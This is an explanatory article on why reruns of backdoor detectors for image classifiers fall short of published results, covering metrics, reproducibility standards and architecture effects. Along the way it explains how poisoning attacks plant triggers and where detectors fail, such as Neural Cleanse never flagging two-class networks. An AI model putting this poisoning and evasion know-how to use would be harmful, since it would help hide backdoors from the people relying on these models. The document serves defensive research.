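# Why Replications of Backdoor Detectors Differ from the Published Results

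## What backdoor detectors do and how they are scored

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor can classify ordinary stop signs correctly but classify any stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed-limit sign. Backdoor detectors are designed to find such behaviour, or the training examples used to plant it, without knowing the trigger. The first backdoor attacks on neural networks date from 2017 and the first countermeasures from 2018. Most work on both concerns image classifiers.

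Papers that introduce backdoor detectors often report near-perfect results, but researchers who rerun the detectors often get worse ones. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) read 183 papers on backdoor defenses and ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own for *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a critical survey of a field). On harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, performance fell far enough to contradict published claims. Such a gap can come partly from a real drop in performance and partly from how results are scored, so interpreting it requires knowing what each detector computes and which number each paper reports.

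### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Backdoor detectors are usually tested on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The training set has 50,000 images, 5,000 in each class, and the test set has 10,000.

Suppose an attacker can tamper with the training images and wants the trained network to classify other objects as birds on command. The attacker takes 500 training images of airplanes, cats, trucks and so on, stamps a small white square in the bottom right corner of each, and changes their labels to "bird". The poisoning ratio is the share of the training set that was altered, here 1% (some papers divide by the size of the target class instead, which gives 10% for the same attack). A network trained on this data learns what birds look like, but it also learns that a white square means "bird", because the square is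 the one thing that all 500 images have in common. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built networks of this kind and found that they did as well on the user's own test images as networks trained on clean data.

Two numbers tell whether the attack worked. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly, and it should stay where it would have been without the attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the network puts in the attacker's class. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, define it in effect as

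$$\mathrm{ASR} = P_{(x,y),\; y \neq t}\{F(T(x)) = t\}$$

where $T$ stamps the trigger on image $x$, $F$ gives the network's predicted class, $y$ is the true class and $t$ the target class. The condition $y \neq t$ leaves out test images that are birds already. Without it, a perfectly innocent network would have an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10, simply because a tenth of the test images are birds.

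Installing a backdoor does not take much poisoned data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, added 250 poisoned images to CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet, a common image-recognition architecture. The ASR ranged from 74% to 99.8%, depending on the trigger and the pair of classes, while clean accuracy stayed around 92 to 93%. A backdoored network used to test a detector is called the victim model.

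The attack on the birds is a dirty-label attack, meaning that the poisoned images carry wrong labels. A person who looks through the images labelled "bird" will notice the trucks. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, saw this as the weak point of earlier attacks and worked on clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned image has a label that fits. Clean-label attacks are difficult because a network can recognise a triggered bird as a bird without using the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore distort the images so that they still look plausible but are hard to classify, which makes the trigger easier to learn than the rest of the image. Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority of evaluations of published defenses used only dirty-label attacks.

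Four attacks recur in tests of detectors:

- BadNets stamps a small patch on the image and changes the label, as in the bird example.
- Blended, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), mixes a key pattern into the image; with a random pattern as the key, 115 poisoned images gave an ASR above 97%.
- WaNet, from *WaNet* (2021), pastes nothing onto the image and instead bends it with a small, smooth distortion that people hardly notice.
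- Narcissus, from *Narcissus* (2022), is a clean-label attack that needs to alter only 0.05% of the training data, which would be 25 images in CIFAR-10.

### Activation Clustering

A sample detector flags individual poisoned training images or triggered inputs, while a model detector classifies a whole network as backdoored or clean. Activation Clustering is a sample detector for training data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, starts from the idea that a backdoored network uses different features to label a real bird and a poisoned truck as "bird". It uses bird features for the real bird, and truck features plus the trigger for the poisoned truck. This difference should show in the activations, the numbers that a layer of the network outputs for a given image.

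1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training image through it and keep the activations of the last hidden layer, one vector per image.
3. Sort the vectors by class. (The text of the paper sorts them by label, the pseudocode by the class that the network predicts.)
4. Within each class, reduce the vectors to ten numbers each by independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals in the data. Six and fourteen worked about as well as ten.
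5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.

K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the detector still needs a rule to decide if one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues offer three rules. One of them, exclusionary reclassification, retrains the network without the suspect cluster and uses the new network to classify the excluded images. If $l$ of these images are assigned their given label and $p$ are assigned the most common other class, a ratio $l/p$ below 1 marks the cluster as poisoned. In the experiments, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

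The rule requires a full retraining for every check, so the paper also offers two substitutes that need less computation. The first compares cluster sizes. A class with 15% poison splits roughly 85 to 15, whereas a clean class splits closer to half and half (70 to 30 at worst), so the defender treats a cluster as poisoned if it is no larger than the biggest share an attacker could plausibly have planted. The second uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the neighbouring one. Chen and colleagues suggest a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15, but in their own results one poisoned class scored 0.09 and some clean classes scored 0.11, so no cut-off classifies all of them correctly. Two people who run "Activation Clustering" and get identical clusters can therefore still flag different images as poisoned if they choose different substitutes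 or cut-offs.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 10% poison, the clusters matched the true division into clean and poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy. All of these experiments used dirty-label poison, which the method depends on. If the poisoned images labeled as birds really are birds, the retrained network will probably classify most of them as birds, and exclusionary reclassification will treat them as clean.

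### Spectral Signatures

Tran and colleagues also read the network's internal representation of each training image, but they rank the images instead of clustering them. Take one class with $n$ images. Let $R(x_i)$ be the vector that a late layer produces for image $x_i$, and $\hat{R}$ the average of these vectors over the class. Subtract the average from each vector, stack the results into a matrix and compute its top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction along which the class varies most. The outlier score of an image is

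$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2 .$$

If the poisoned images are separated from the clean ones, that gap is a large source of variation, so $v$ points roughly from one group to the other and the poisoned images get high scores. The defender deletes the $1.5\,\varepsilon$ highest-scoring images from each class, where $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the number of poisoned images, and retrains from scratch.

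Tran and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for this to work. Write $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ for the means of the clean and the poisoned group, let $\sigma^2$ bound the variance of either group in any direction, and let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the poisoned fraction of the class. The method can separate the groups if

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon} .$$

The guarantee is more likely to hold when the clean examples in a class are close together and the poisoned examples are far from them. The rarer the poisoned examples are, the farther away they must be.

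The method never concludes that a dataset is clean. With $\varepsilon = 250$, it deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, or 3,750 in total. At most 250 of those can be poisoned, so however good the ranking is, the method also deletes at least 3,500 of the 50,000 clean images, or 7%. This loss is tolerable if the aim is a safe network, since clean accuracy in the experiments barely changed after retraining, but the method looks much worse when it is scored on false alarms.

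*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, lists clean-label poison among the most troublesome cases for spectral filters because attackers can craft it to lie in or near the region that legitimate images occupy. The gap between the two means then shrinks, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### STRIP

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures need the training data. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) assumes a defender who has only a trained network and a few clean images, and who wants to check inputs as they arrive. It uses the strength of a good trigger to detect it. Such a trigger determines the network's prediction whatever else is in the image, so it should still do so when the defender deliberately corrupts the image.

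For each incoming image, STRIP draws $N$ clean images at random (100 in the main experiments) and blends each of them with the incoming one. A photograph of a dog, mixed with 100 other photographs, will usually produce a scatter of uncertain predictions. A dog with the trigger on it comes out as "bird" nearly every time. For the $n$-th blend the network gives probabilities $y_1, \dots, y_M$ over the $M$ classes, and STRIP computes their entropy and then the average over all blends:

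$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i , \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n .$$

The detector marks an input as triggered if its $H$ is at or below a chosen boundary. The formula averages the uncertainty of the individual blends but does not compare the blends with one another, so a network that confidently called one blend a cat and the next a ship would also have an $H$ near zero. The scores therefore depend on how confident the victim model is in general, which varies with its training.

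The defender sets the boundary from clean images alone. Gao and colleagues assume that the entropies of clean inputs follow a normal distribution, choose a false alarm rate and use the matching percentile as the boundary. For a small trigger on CIFAR-10, the clean entropies had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A 1% false alarm rate puts the boundary 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at about 0.27, and the published value is 0.28. At that boundary, STRIP missed none of 2,000 triggered images. On MNIST, with a small square as the trigger, it missed 1.85% at the same false alarm rate, although the headline claim of a miss rate under 1% holds as an average over the five combinations of dataset and trigger.

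Researchers disagree about how far this carries over to other triggers. Gao and colleagues concede that, without access to triggered examples, STRIP appears ineffective against a trigger that works only on images from certain classes. Qi and colleagues consider it well understood that the low-entropy assumption fails for many attacks whose triggers are not confined to one spot. Yet the detector made no errors in the STRIP paper's test with a translucent Hello Kitty picture laid over the entire image. The lowest clean entropy in that test was 0.0035 and the highest triggered entropy was 0.0024, a gap small enough that a slightly different network could easily have closed it.

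### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) presents a model detector that treats a backdoor as a shortcut. In a backdoored network, a small change, the trigger, can move any image into the target class, while moving every image into another class takes a much larger change. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest patch that sends every image there, then checks whether any patch is suspiciously small.

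A candidate trigger consists of a colour pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel and says how far the pattern covers the image at that point. In row $i$, column $j$ and colour channel $c$, the altered image is

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j,c} .$$

For a class $y_t$ the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\, |m|$$

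over a set of clean images. The loss $\ell$ is small when the network $f$ puts the altered images in class $y_t$, and $|m|$, the L1 norm, is the sum of all values in the mask, in other words the size of the patch. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in $y_t$.

This gives one norm per class, and an outlier test then compares the norms. The test uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the norms' distances from their own median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the scale of a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its norm from the median, divided by the scaled MAD. Wang and colleagues flag a class, and hence the network, if the class's index exceeds 2 and its norm is below the median.

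The *Neural Cleanse* code repository, which also warns that a wrong configuration can ruin detection, contains a sample output for a backdoored traffic-sign network with 43 classes. The median norm is 64.47, the scaled MAD is 13.24, and class 33 has a norm of only 16.12:

$$\frac{64.47 - 16.12}{13.24} = 3.65 .$$

The index is well above 2, so the network counts as backdoored. Without the constant, the MAD would be 8.93 and the index 5.41. Leaving it out can also produce a false positive, because a clean network with a correct index of 1.5 would rise to 2.2 and count as backdoored.

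In the paper's tests, all six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. Wang and colleagues justify the threshold of 2 by noting that a point with a higher index has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, but that probability applies to a single class, and the detector tests every class. If the norms of a clean ten-class network were independent draws from a normal distribution, at least one would be low enough to be flagged about one time in five. Wang and colleagues point out that real norms are not normally distributed, so the true rate could be higher or lower. On a backdoored face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the detector flagged the target class but also wrongly flagged 23 others.

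All four detectors take their measurements from a trained network. Qi and colleagues, writing about sample detectors, call this the post-hoc workflow, in which the defender lets the attack proceed and then hopes it has left a usable trace. The defender doesn't control this trace, which can be faint when there is little poison and differs between datasets. Two teams with identical detector code can therefore get different results solely because they trained different victim models.

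### What the scores measure

For a sample detector the basic figures are two rates. If the detector flags a set $S$ out of a dataset with poisoned items $P$ and clean items $C$, then

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \frac{|S \cap P|}{|P|}, \qquad \mathrm{FPR} = \frac{|S \cap C|}{|C|} .$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned items that the detector catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items that it flags. Reported FPRs can still differ depending on which clean items are counted. In the Spectral Signatures example with 250 poisoned images, a perfect ranking has an FPR of 7% over the whole of CIFAR-10 but only 2.5% within the target class, where the detector removes 125 of 5,000 clean images.

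None of the four original papers gives its main results in this form. Gao and colleagues come closest, since their false rejection rate is the FPR and their false acceptance rate is 1 minus the TPR. Chen and colleagues report accuracy and the F1 score, which combines the TPR with precision, the share of flagged items that are poisoned. Wang and colleagues plot anomaly indices. Tran and colleagues count the poisoned images that survive the filter and then measure the ASR of the retrained network. In one of their runs, 57 of 250 poisoned images survived, a TPR of 77%, but the ASR after retraining fell to 2%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. Someone who repeated this run and correctly reported "77% detected" would seem to contradict the paper's claim that the attack is gone, which is also correct.

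Accuracy and F1 mislead in another way, because they depend on how much of the data is poisoned. If 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images are poisoned, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% catches 475 of them but also flags 2,475 clean images.

| Measure | This detector | A detector that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 95% | 0% |
| FPR | 5% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 99% |
| Precision | 16% | undefined |
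| F1 score | 28% | 0% |

The useless detector has higher accuracy than the working one. If 10% of the data were poisoned instead of 1%, the working detector's F1 score would rise from 28% to 79%, even with the same TPR and FPR.

Most detectors give every item a score and flag those whose score passes a threshold. Many newer papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which avoids the choice of a threshold. The ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from its strictest setting to its loosest. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

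AUROC doesn't determine a detector's TPR at a given FPR. A detector that ranks 90% of the poisoned images above every clean image and the other 10% below all of them has an AUROC of 0.90, and it can catch 90% of the poisoned images with no false positives. A detector that ranks all the poisoned images just below the top tenth of the clean images has the same AUROC but catches nothing at any FPR under 10%. A replication that reports an AUROC of 0.90 is therefore compatible with an original claim of 90% detection at a 1% FPR, but also with the detector catching nothing at that FPR.

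Model detectors classify whole networks, so their detection accuracy is the share of networks, backdoored and clean together, that they classify correctly. Like sample-level accuracy, it depends on the mix. On 90 backdoored and 10 clean networks, a detector that flags every network scores 90%. Model-level accuracy is also usually measured on few cases, because each one requires training a network. The Neural Cleanse paper reports six out of six, but a detector that catches only 61% of such backdoored networks would also get six out of six about one time in twenty.

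A TPR over 500 poisoned images can be less reliable than you would expect from the sample size. If all 500 were used to train one victim model, their scores all reflect the peculiarities of that training run, and a second run with another random seed can shift them all together.

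## What counts as a failed reproduction

A researcher who reruns a detector on a newly trained victim model should expect a somewhat different figure from the published one, because the new model can shift all of the detector's scores. Whether the difference counts against the original paper depends on what the researcher kept the same and how much the figure varies by chance.

### Reproduction, replication and generalisation

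Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, examined 744 machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences. They took their definitions from the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019):

- Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the original data and code under the original conditions of analysis.
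- Replicability means getting consistent results in separate studies of the same question, each with its own data.
- Generalisability is the extent to which results also hold in contexts or populations unlike the original one.

Older papers may use the first two words the other way round. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, defined "reproducibility" in 2016 as requiring a different experimental setup, then swapped its terms in 2020 (Olszewski, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a Unified Approach of Applied Replicability for Computer Security*).

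In backdoor research, "its own data" refers to the scores that a detector gives on victim models, since nearly all researchers use the same few image sets. The counterpart of a new sample of patients is therefore a new set of trained networks.

Suppose a paper introduces a detector with a true positive rate of 95% on a ResNet-18, and another team reruns the authors' code with the same data and settings. This is a reproduction. A clear mismatch contradicts the paper directly, because the authors reported that this code gave 95%. The National Academies expect identical values in many such cases but accept a range of variation for some research questions. They list deep learning among the areas where researchers are still working out how wide that range is. If the code fails to run, the claim remains untested. This was the most common outcome when Olszewski and colleagues tried 298 repositories.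 A match doesn't show that the code is correct, because rerunning code repeats its errors. If Wang and colleagues had left the constant 1.4826 out of their Neural Cleanse code, everyone who reran it would have found the same inflated anomaly indices.

When another team rewrites the detector in a different software framework and trains its own ResNet-18s, that is a replication. Teams sometimes have to rewrite the code. The most common problem for Olszewski and colleagues was outdated software packages, and some repositories from as late as 2022 needed a version of TensorFlow that the standard installer no longer provides. A lower result in a replication can contradict the claim that the method works as described, even if the original number is correct. But the cause may instead be a bug in the new code or an important detail missing from the paper.

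Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, treats missing detail as a fault in the paper. He tried to implement 255 machine-learning papers without looking at their code, because he thought a sound paper should pass this test. He lists discrepancies between code and description as one reason papers fail it. The Activation Clustering paper has a similar problem, since its text and pseudocode sort the activations differently. The National Academies are more cautious and warn that a single failed replication does not conclusively refute the original claim.

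The last team runs the detector on a vision transformer, which is built quite differently from a ResNet, and gets a TPR of 40%. This tests generalisation, so both figures can be right. The result contradicts the paper only if its authors claimed that the detector works on any network. Authors often leave it unclear how broad their claim is, which is why the National Academies ask them to discuss which features of a method others could vary without affecting the result.

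The same reasoning applies to a new attack. Olszewski, Tucker and colleagues point out that a replication can fail because it makes different assumptions about what the attacker can do, even when the original work is sound. Testing Activation Clustering on clean-label poison would be an example. Abad and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that their results contradict published claims, at least where the original tests used only small images and simple triggers. If a defense tested only that way fails on ImageNet-1K, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the failure contradicts any claim of general protection but not the reported figures.

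Many checks fall between these cases. Olszewski, Tucker and colleagues therefore split an experiment into five parts (the problem, the domain, the method, the data and the analysis) and mark each as the same or different. That gives $2^5 = 32$ combinations, only one of which is a full reproduction. A team that rewrites the detector but runs it on the original trained networks changes only the method, so differences in victim-model training cannot explain a shortfall.

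### What the recommended network leaves open

A team that uses the recommended model structure avoids testing generalisation to a new architecture by accident. It keeps the type and arrangement of the layers, and therefore roughly the kind of internal representation that the detector reads. Most other choices remain open:

| Left open | How two teams can differ |
|---|---|
| Width and variant | One ResNet-18, designed for large photographs, shrinks a 32 by 32 image to 8 by 8 before the first main block; another, adapted to small images, keeps the full size |
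| Layer read | The last hidden layer or an earlier one |
| Input normalisation | Pixel values between 0 and 1 or rescaled around zero; trigger added before or after rescaling |
| Augmentation | With random cropping, some training images lose a small corner patch; with mirroring, the patch changes sides |
| Epochs (passes through the training data) | A fixed number or a stopping rule |
| Learning-rate schedule | When and how far the size of the training steps falls |
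| Poisoning ratio | 1% of the whole training set or 1% of the target class |
| Attack code | Size, position and opacity of the trigger; which images the attacker may pick |
| Detector settings | Cut-offs, number of blended images, length of the trigger search |
| Random seed | Initial weights, order of the training images, choice of images to poison |

Several of these choices enter the detectors' formulas directly. Longer training usually makes a network more confident, which lowers STRIP's entropy scores for both clean and triggered images. If the poisoned fraction of a class falls from 10% to 1%, the guarantee for Spectral Signatures requires a squared distance ten times as large. The seed also matters. In *Well, It Worked on My Computer*, a talk on his group's studies, Olszewski (2024) says that randomness in initialisation, training and data selection affects reproducibility, sometimes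 significantly.

The original paper often does not specify these choices. Of the 744 papers that Olszewski and colleagues read, 267 gave no hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) and another 165 gave only some. The training procedure was missing from 168 papers, and 166 described it incompletely, for example by leaving out the number of epochs. These counts cover machine-learning papers in security generally, not just those on backdoor detectors.

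Such omissions probably matter. In Raff's data, whether a paper specified its hyperparameters was significantly related to whether he replicated it ($p < 0.001$), while the availability of the authors' code was not ($p = 0.21$). This evidence is only correlational. It comes from one researcher's attempts, and he excluded any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding. But it is consistent with the idea that someone who writes new code needs the settings most. A team that uses the recommended ResNet-18 and still gets a worse figure can rule out a change of architecture as the cause, but its setup may still differ from the original on every line of the table.

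### How large a difference has to be

The National Academies found no standard test across the sciences for how close two results must be to count as consistent, and Olszewski, Tucker and colleagues do not specify what makes an outcome successful.

Researchers often choose a fixed tolerance. Olszewski and colleagues count a result as reproduced if it comes within 5% of the published metric, which could mean 5% of the published value or five percentage points. The two readings hardly differ for a published TPR of 90%, where the lower limit is 85.5% or 85%. But for a published FPR of 1%, the upper limit is 1.05% or 6%. With 49,500 clean images, those limits allow about 520 or 2,970 false alarms.

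They applied the rule generously. They normally ran each artifact once, retried it only if it had not run and a second reviewer saw a possible workaround, and kept the most positive result. But they limited training to ten hours, which can make a result look worse than it is.

Other researchers use different thresholds. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning claims, uses a tolerance of 5% of the published value unless the original paper set its own. *Reproducibility and Geometric Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2024), a study of research on graph neural networks, treats differences above roughly 1 to 2% as small deviations and those above roughly 10 to 20% as strong ones. Olszewski and colleagues liken their tolerance to Raff's, but Raff accepted results within 10% of the published numbers, and only as a last resort. If the published TPR is 90%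 and a replication gets 83%, the replication fails under both 5% rules but passes under Raff's.

Raff preferred to check claims rather than numbers. He counted a paper as replicated if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims. For comparisons with other methods, he wanted at least 90% of the rankings to match, and for reported speed-ups of several hundred times, he accepted a result of the same order of magnitude. By these criteria, he replicated 162 of the 255 papers. Checking claims makes sense for detectors because their authors often claim to beat earlier ones. If a reimplemented detector and the detectors it is compared with all score ten points lower than in the original paper, the ranking is still confirmed, even though the published rates look doubtful.

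A fixed tolerance also ignores how many cases a figure rests on. Suppose the authors of a model detector report that it caught 9 of 10 backdoored networks. A replication with ten networks can score 80%, 90% or 100% but nothing in between, so only another 9 out of 10 falls within 5%. If the detector's true rate is exactly 90%, the probability of this result is

$$10 \times 0.9^9 \times 0.1 = 0.39 ,$$

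which means that a flawless replication fails the test 61% of the time. Even if the team also accepts 10 out of 10, it still fails 26% of the time.

A confidence interval shows how little ten networks can establish. The Clopper–Pearson method, also called the exact method, takes the counts and finds the true rates that are compatible with them. For 9 out of 10, the lower end of the 95% interval is the rate $p$ at which a result of 9 or more would have a probability of only 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which a result of 9 or fewer would:

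$$10\,p^9(1-p) + p^{10} = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.555, \qquad 1 - p^{10} = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.997 .$$

If a detector catches 9 out of 10 backdoored models in the original paper, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is 55.5% to 99.7%. If a replication catches 7 out of 10, the interval is 34.8% to 93.3%. These intervals overlap widely, but overlap is only a rough guide, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test, which compares two small sets of counts, gives $p = 0.58$. If both teams' detectors had the same true rate, a gap at least this large would be more likely than not. The two results are therefore compatible, even though one team would report 90% and the other 70%.

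Ten networks is a realistic number, since Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models to test Neural Cleanse and two newer model detectors. To reliably tell a true rate of 90% from one of 70% (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level), each team would need about 60 networks. Telling 95% from 90% would take over 400 each. Most tests of model detectors therefore use far too few networks to apply a tolerance of five percentage points.

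Even when a sample detector is scored on hundreds of poisoned images, its score can depend on a single training run, and measuring how much requires repeating the whole experiment. Abad and colleagues ran the experiment ten times for each of a range of defenses, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and a BadNets attack with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable across runs for most defenses, but the attack success rate varied strongly for more than half.

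This is good evidence that a single run can mislead, but it concerns the ASR that remains after the defense, which need not vary with the detection rate. A detector may miss 20 poisoned images in one run and 60 in the next. If the attack needs 100 to install the backdoor, the ASR may barely change, but if it needs 40, the ASR may jump. Some of the fluctuation may also come from the attack, since 0.5% was the lowest nonzero poisoning ratio in the study and some networks may have learned the trigger better than others.

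Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of repeated runs alongside the average. A replicating team can then check whether the published figure looks like one more draw from its own runs. Suppose the original authors reported a TPR of 95% from one run, and a replication averages 90% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the runs vary roughly normally, a further run should fall, with 95% probability, within

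$$90 \pm 2.26 \times 4 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{10}} = 90 \pm 9.5 ,$$

that is, between 80.5% and 99.5%. The published 95% fits comfortably. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the range would shrink to between 87.6% and 92.4%, and the same five-point gap would be hard to put down to chance. This calculation assumes that the published run was an ordinary one. If the original authors had made ten runs and published the best, their figure would lie about 1.5 standard deviations above the true average, or 6 points in the first example, even if the replication had copied everything correctly.

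## When the network differs from the one the detector was built on

Replacing the recommended network changes the inputs to the detector's formula. Sometimes this shifts the results only slightly, but in at least one case it makes the formula give the same answer for every network, backdoored or clean.

### How the architecture enters the calculation

A network's depth is the number of layers between the image and the prediction. Neural Cleanse improves its candidate trigger in small steps, and at each step it computes, through all of these layers, how a change to the mask would affect the prediction. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures use only a single late layer, but what that layer represents depends on the layers before it.

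A layer's width is the number of values it outputs. The last hidden layer of a standard ResNet-18 outputs 512 numbers per image, and that of a ResNet-50 outputs 2,048. Activation Clustering reduces either output to ten numbers, so it discards more from the wider layer. Spectral Signatures estimates a direction with one entry for each of the layer's outputs, so with ResNet-50 it must estimate four times as many entries from the same 5,000 images per class.

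The choice of layer also affects whether the guarantee in Spectral Signatures holds. The guarantee depends on how far apart the clean and poisoned groups are relative to the spread inside each group, so it can hold for one layer and fail for another where the groups overlap more. A uniform difference in scale between networks has no effect, because doubling all the activations quadruples both sides of the condition.

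STRIP's entropy score can be at most $\log_2 M$ for a network with $M$ output classes, which is 1 for two classes, 3.3 for ten and 6.6 for a hundred. The published boundary of 0.28 for a CIFAR-10 network therefore means little for a network with 100 classes, and the defender has to recompute it from clean images. Neural Cleanse's outlier test uses one norm per class, so it has little to compare when there are few classes and more chances of a false alarm when there are many.

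The largest difference is between convolution and attention. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image and combines neighbouring pixels first. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and uses attention, which lets each patch draw information from every other patch. Many ViTs add a CLS token, an extra element that collects information from all patches and is used to make the final prediction. On such a network, a detector that reads "the last hidden layer" usually gets the CLS token's vector, whereas on a ResNet it gets an average over image positions. ViTs pretrained on photographs also often take images of 224 by 224 pixels. If a team enlarges CIFAR-10 images to that size, Neural Cleanse has to set 50,176 mask values instead of 1,024.

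Even two networks called ResNet-18 can differ in the output of their last block. In the version designed for large photographs, a CIFAR-10 image has shrunk to a single position by that block. In the version adapted to small images, a 4 by 4 grid remains, and the network averages over all 16 positions. A detector receives 512 numbers either way, so the user can't tell from the size of the input that the numbers represent different things. Another variant, PreActResNet, applies normalisation and the activation function before each convolution instead of after it. Abad and colleagues count it as a ResNet in their survey, along with ResNet-18, ResNet-101 and WideResNet, so "tested on ResNets" can refer to quite different networks.

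### Networks with two classes

The clearest failure comes from the number of classes. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, worked from the original authors' code for three model detectors, including Neural Cleanse. They prove that its outlier test cannot detect a backdoor in a network with two classes:

1. The trigger search returns one norm per class, $t_1$ and $t_2$. Let $t_1$ be the smaller.
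2. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, $(t_1+t_2)/2$.
3. Both norms lie equally far from the midpoint, at a distance of $(t_2-t_1)/2$.
4. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of these two equal distances, so it is also $(t_2-t_1)/2$.
5. The anomaly index divides the distance by 1.4826 times the MAD, and the norms cancel:

$$\frac{(t_2-t_1)/2}{1.4826 \times (t_2-t_1)/2} = \frac{1}{1.4826} = 0.67 .$$

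The anomaly index is 0.67 whether the two trigger norms are 5 and 500 or 499 and 500. Since the threshold is 2, Neural Cleanse classifies every two-class network as clean. The trigger search may still have worked, and a person who saw norms of 5 and 500 would be suspicious.

Adding a third class lets the index exceed 2, but only if the smallest norm is at least about three times as far from the median as the largest is. Norms of 10, 80 and 110 give an index of 1.57, so the detector labels the network clean even though the smallest trigger is an eighth the size of the next.

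### Deeper networks

Qiu and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse on four large networks. They trained one clean and one backdoored copy of each on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The triggers were a white square and a white triangle that covered 3.5% of the image. Neural Cleanse should find triggers of this kind. All eight backdoors had an attack success rate above 99%.

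| Network | Layers | Parameters | Result on CIFAR-10 | Result on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | 39.0 million | Both copies classified correctly | Both copies flagged |
| ResNet101 | 101 | 42.5 million | Neither copy flagged | Both copies flagged |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | 41.2 million | Neither copy flagged | Neither copy flagged |
| ResNeXt152 | 152 | 33.2 million | Neither copy flagged | Neither copy flagged |

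Neural Cleanse flagged three of the eight backdoored networks and two of the eight clean ones, which is hardly better than guessing. Qiu and colleagues conclude that it always mistakes deeper backdoored networks for clean ones, but in their results it flagged the backdoored ResNet101 on GTSRB. It also flagged the clean copy, so it did not tell the two apart.

The false alarms may have more to do with the number of classes than with depth. The rough calculation that gave a false alarm rate of about 20% for clean ten-class networks gives about 63% for 43 classes, and both false alarms occurred on GTSRB, which has 43 classes.

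The missed backdoors fit an explanation based on depth better. Qiu and colleagues report that the gap between the indices of the clean and the backdoored copy shrank as the networks got deeper. On deeper networks, the reconstructed triggers also looked less like the white square or triangle and more like features of the target class. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the more abstract features of complex networks make the search harder. Size is an unlikely cause, because the deepest network has the fewest parameters. But VGG19 differs from the others in more than depth. It is a plain chain of layers, while the others have shortcut connections, parallel branches or both. There was also only one pair of networks per combination, so a second training run could have changed several entries in the table.

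Architecture can change how strict a fixed cut-off is. ABS, one of the other two detectors in the study, stimulates individual neurons, reconstructs a trigger for the suspicious ones and flags the network if such a trigger works on more than 88% of images. On CIFAR-10, the best reconstructed trigger worked on 58% of images for a clean VGG16 but only 21% for a clean ResNet18, so the same cut-off leaves a much smaller margin against false alarms on VGG16. ABS scores also depend heavily on the poisoning ratio, and differences caused by that ratio can easily be mistaken for effects of architecture.

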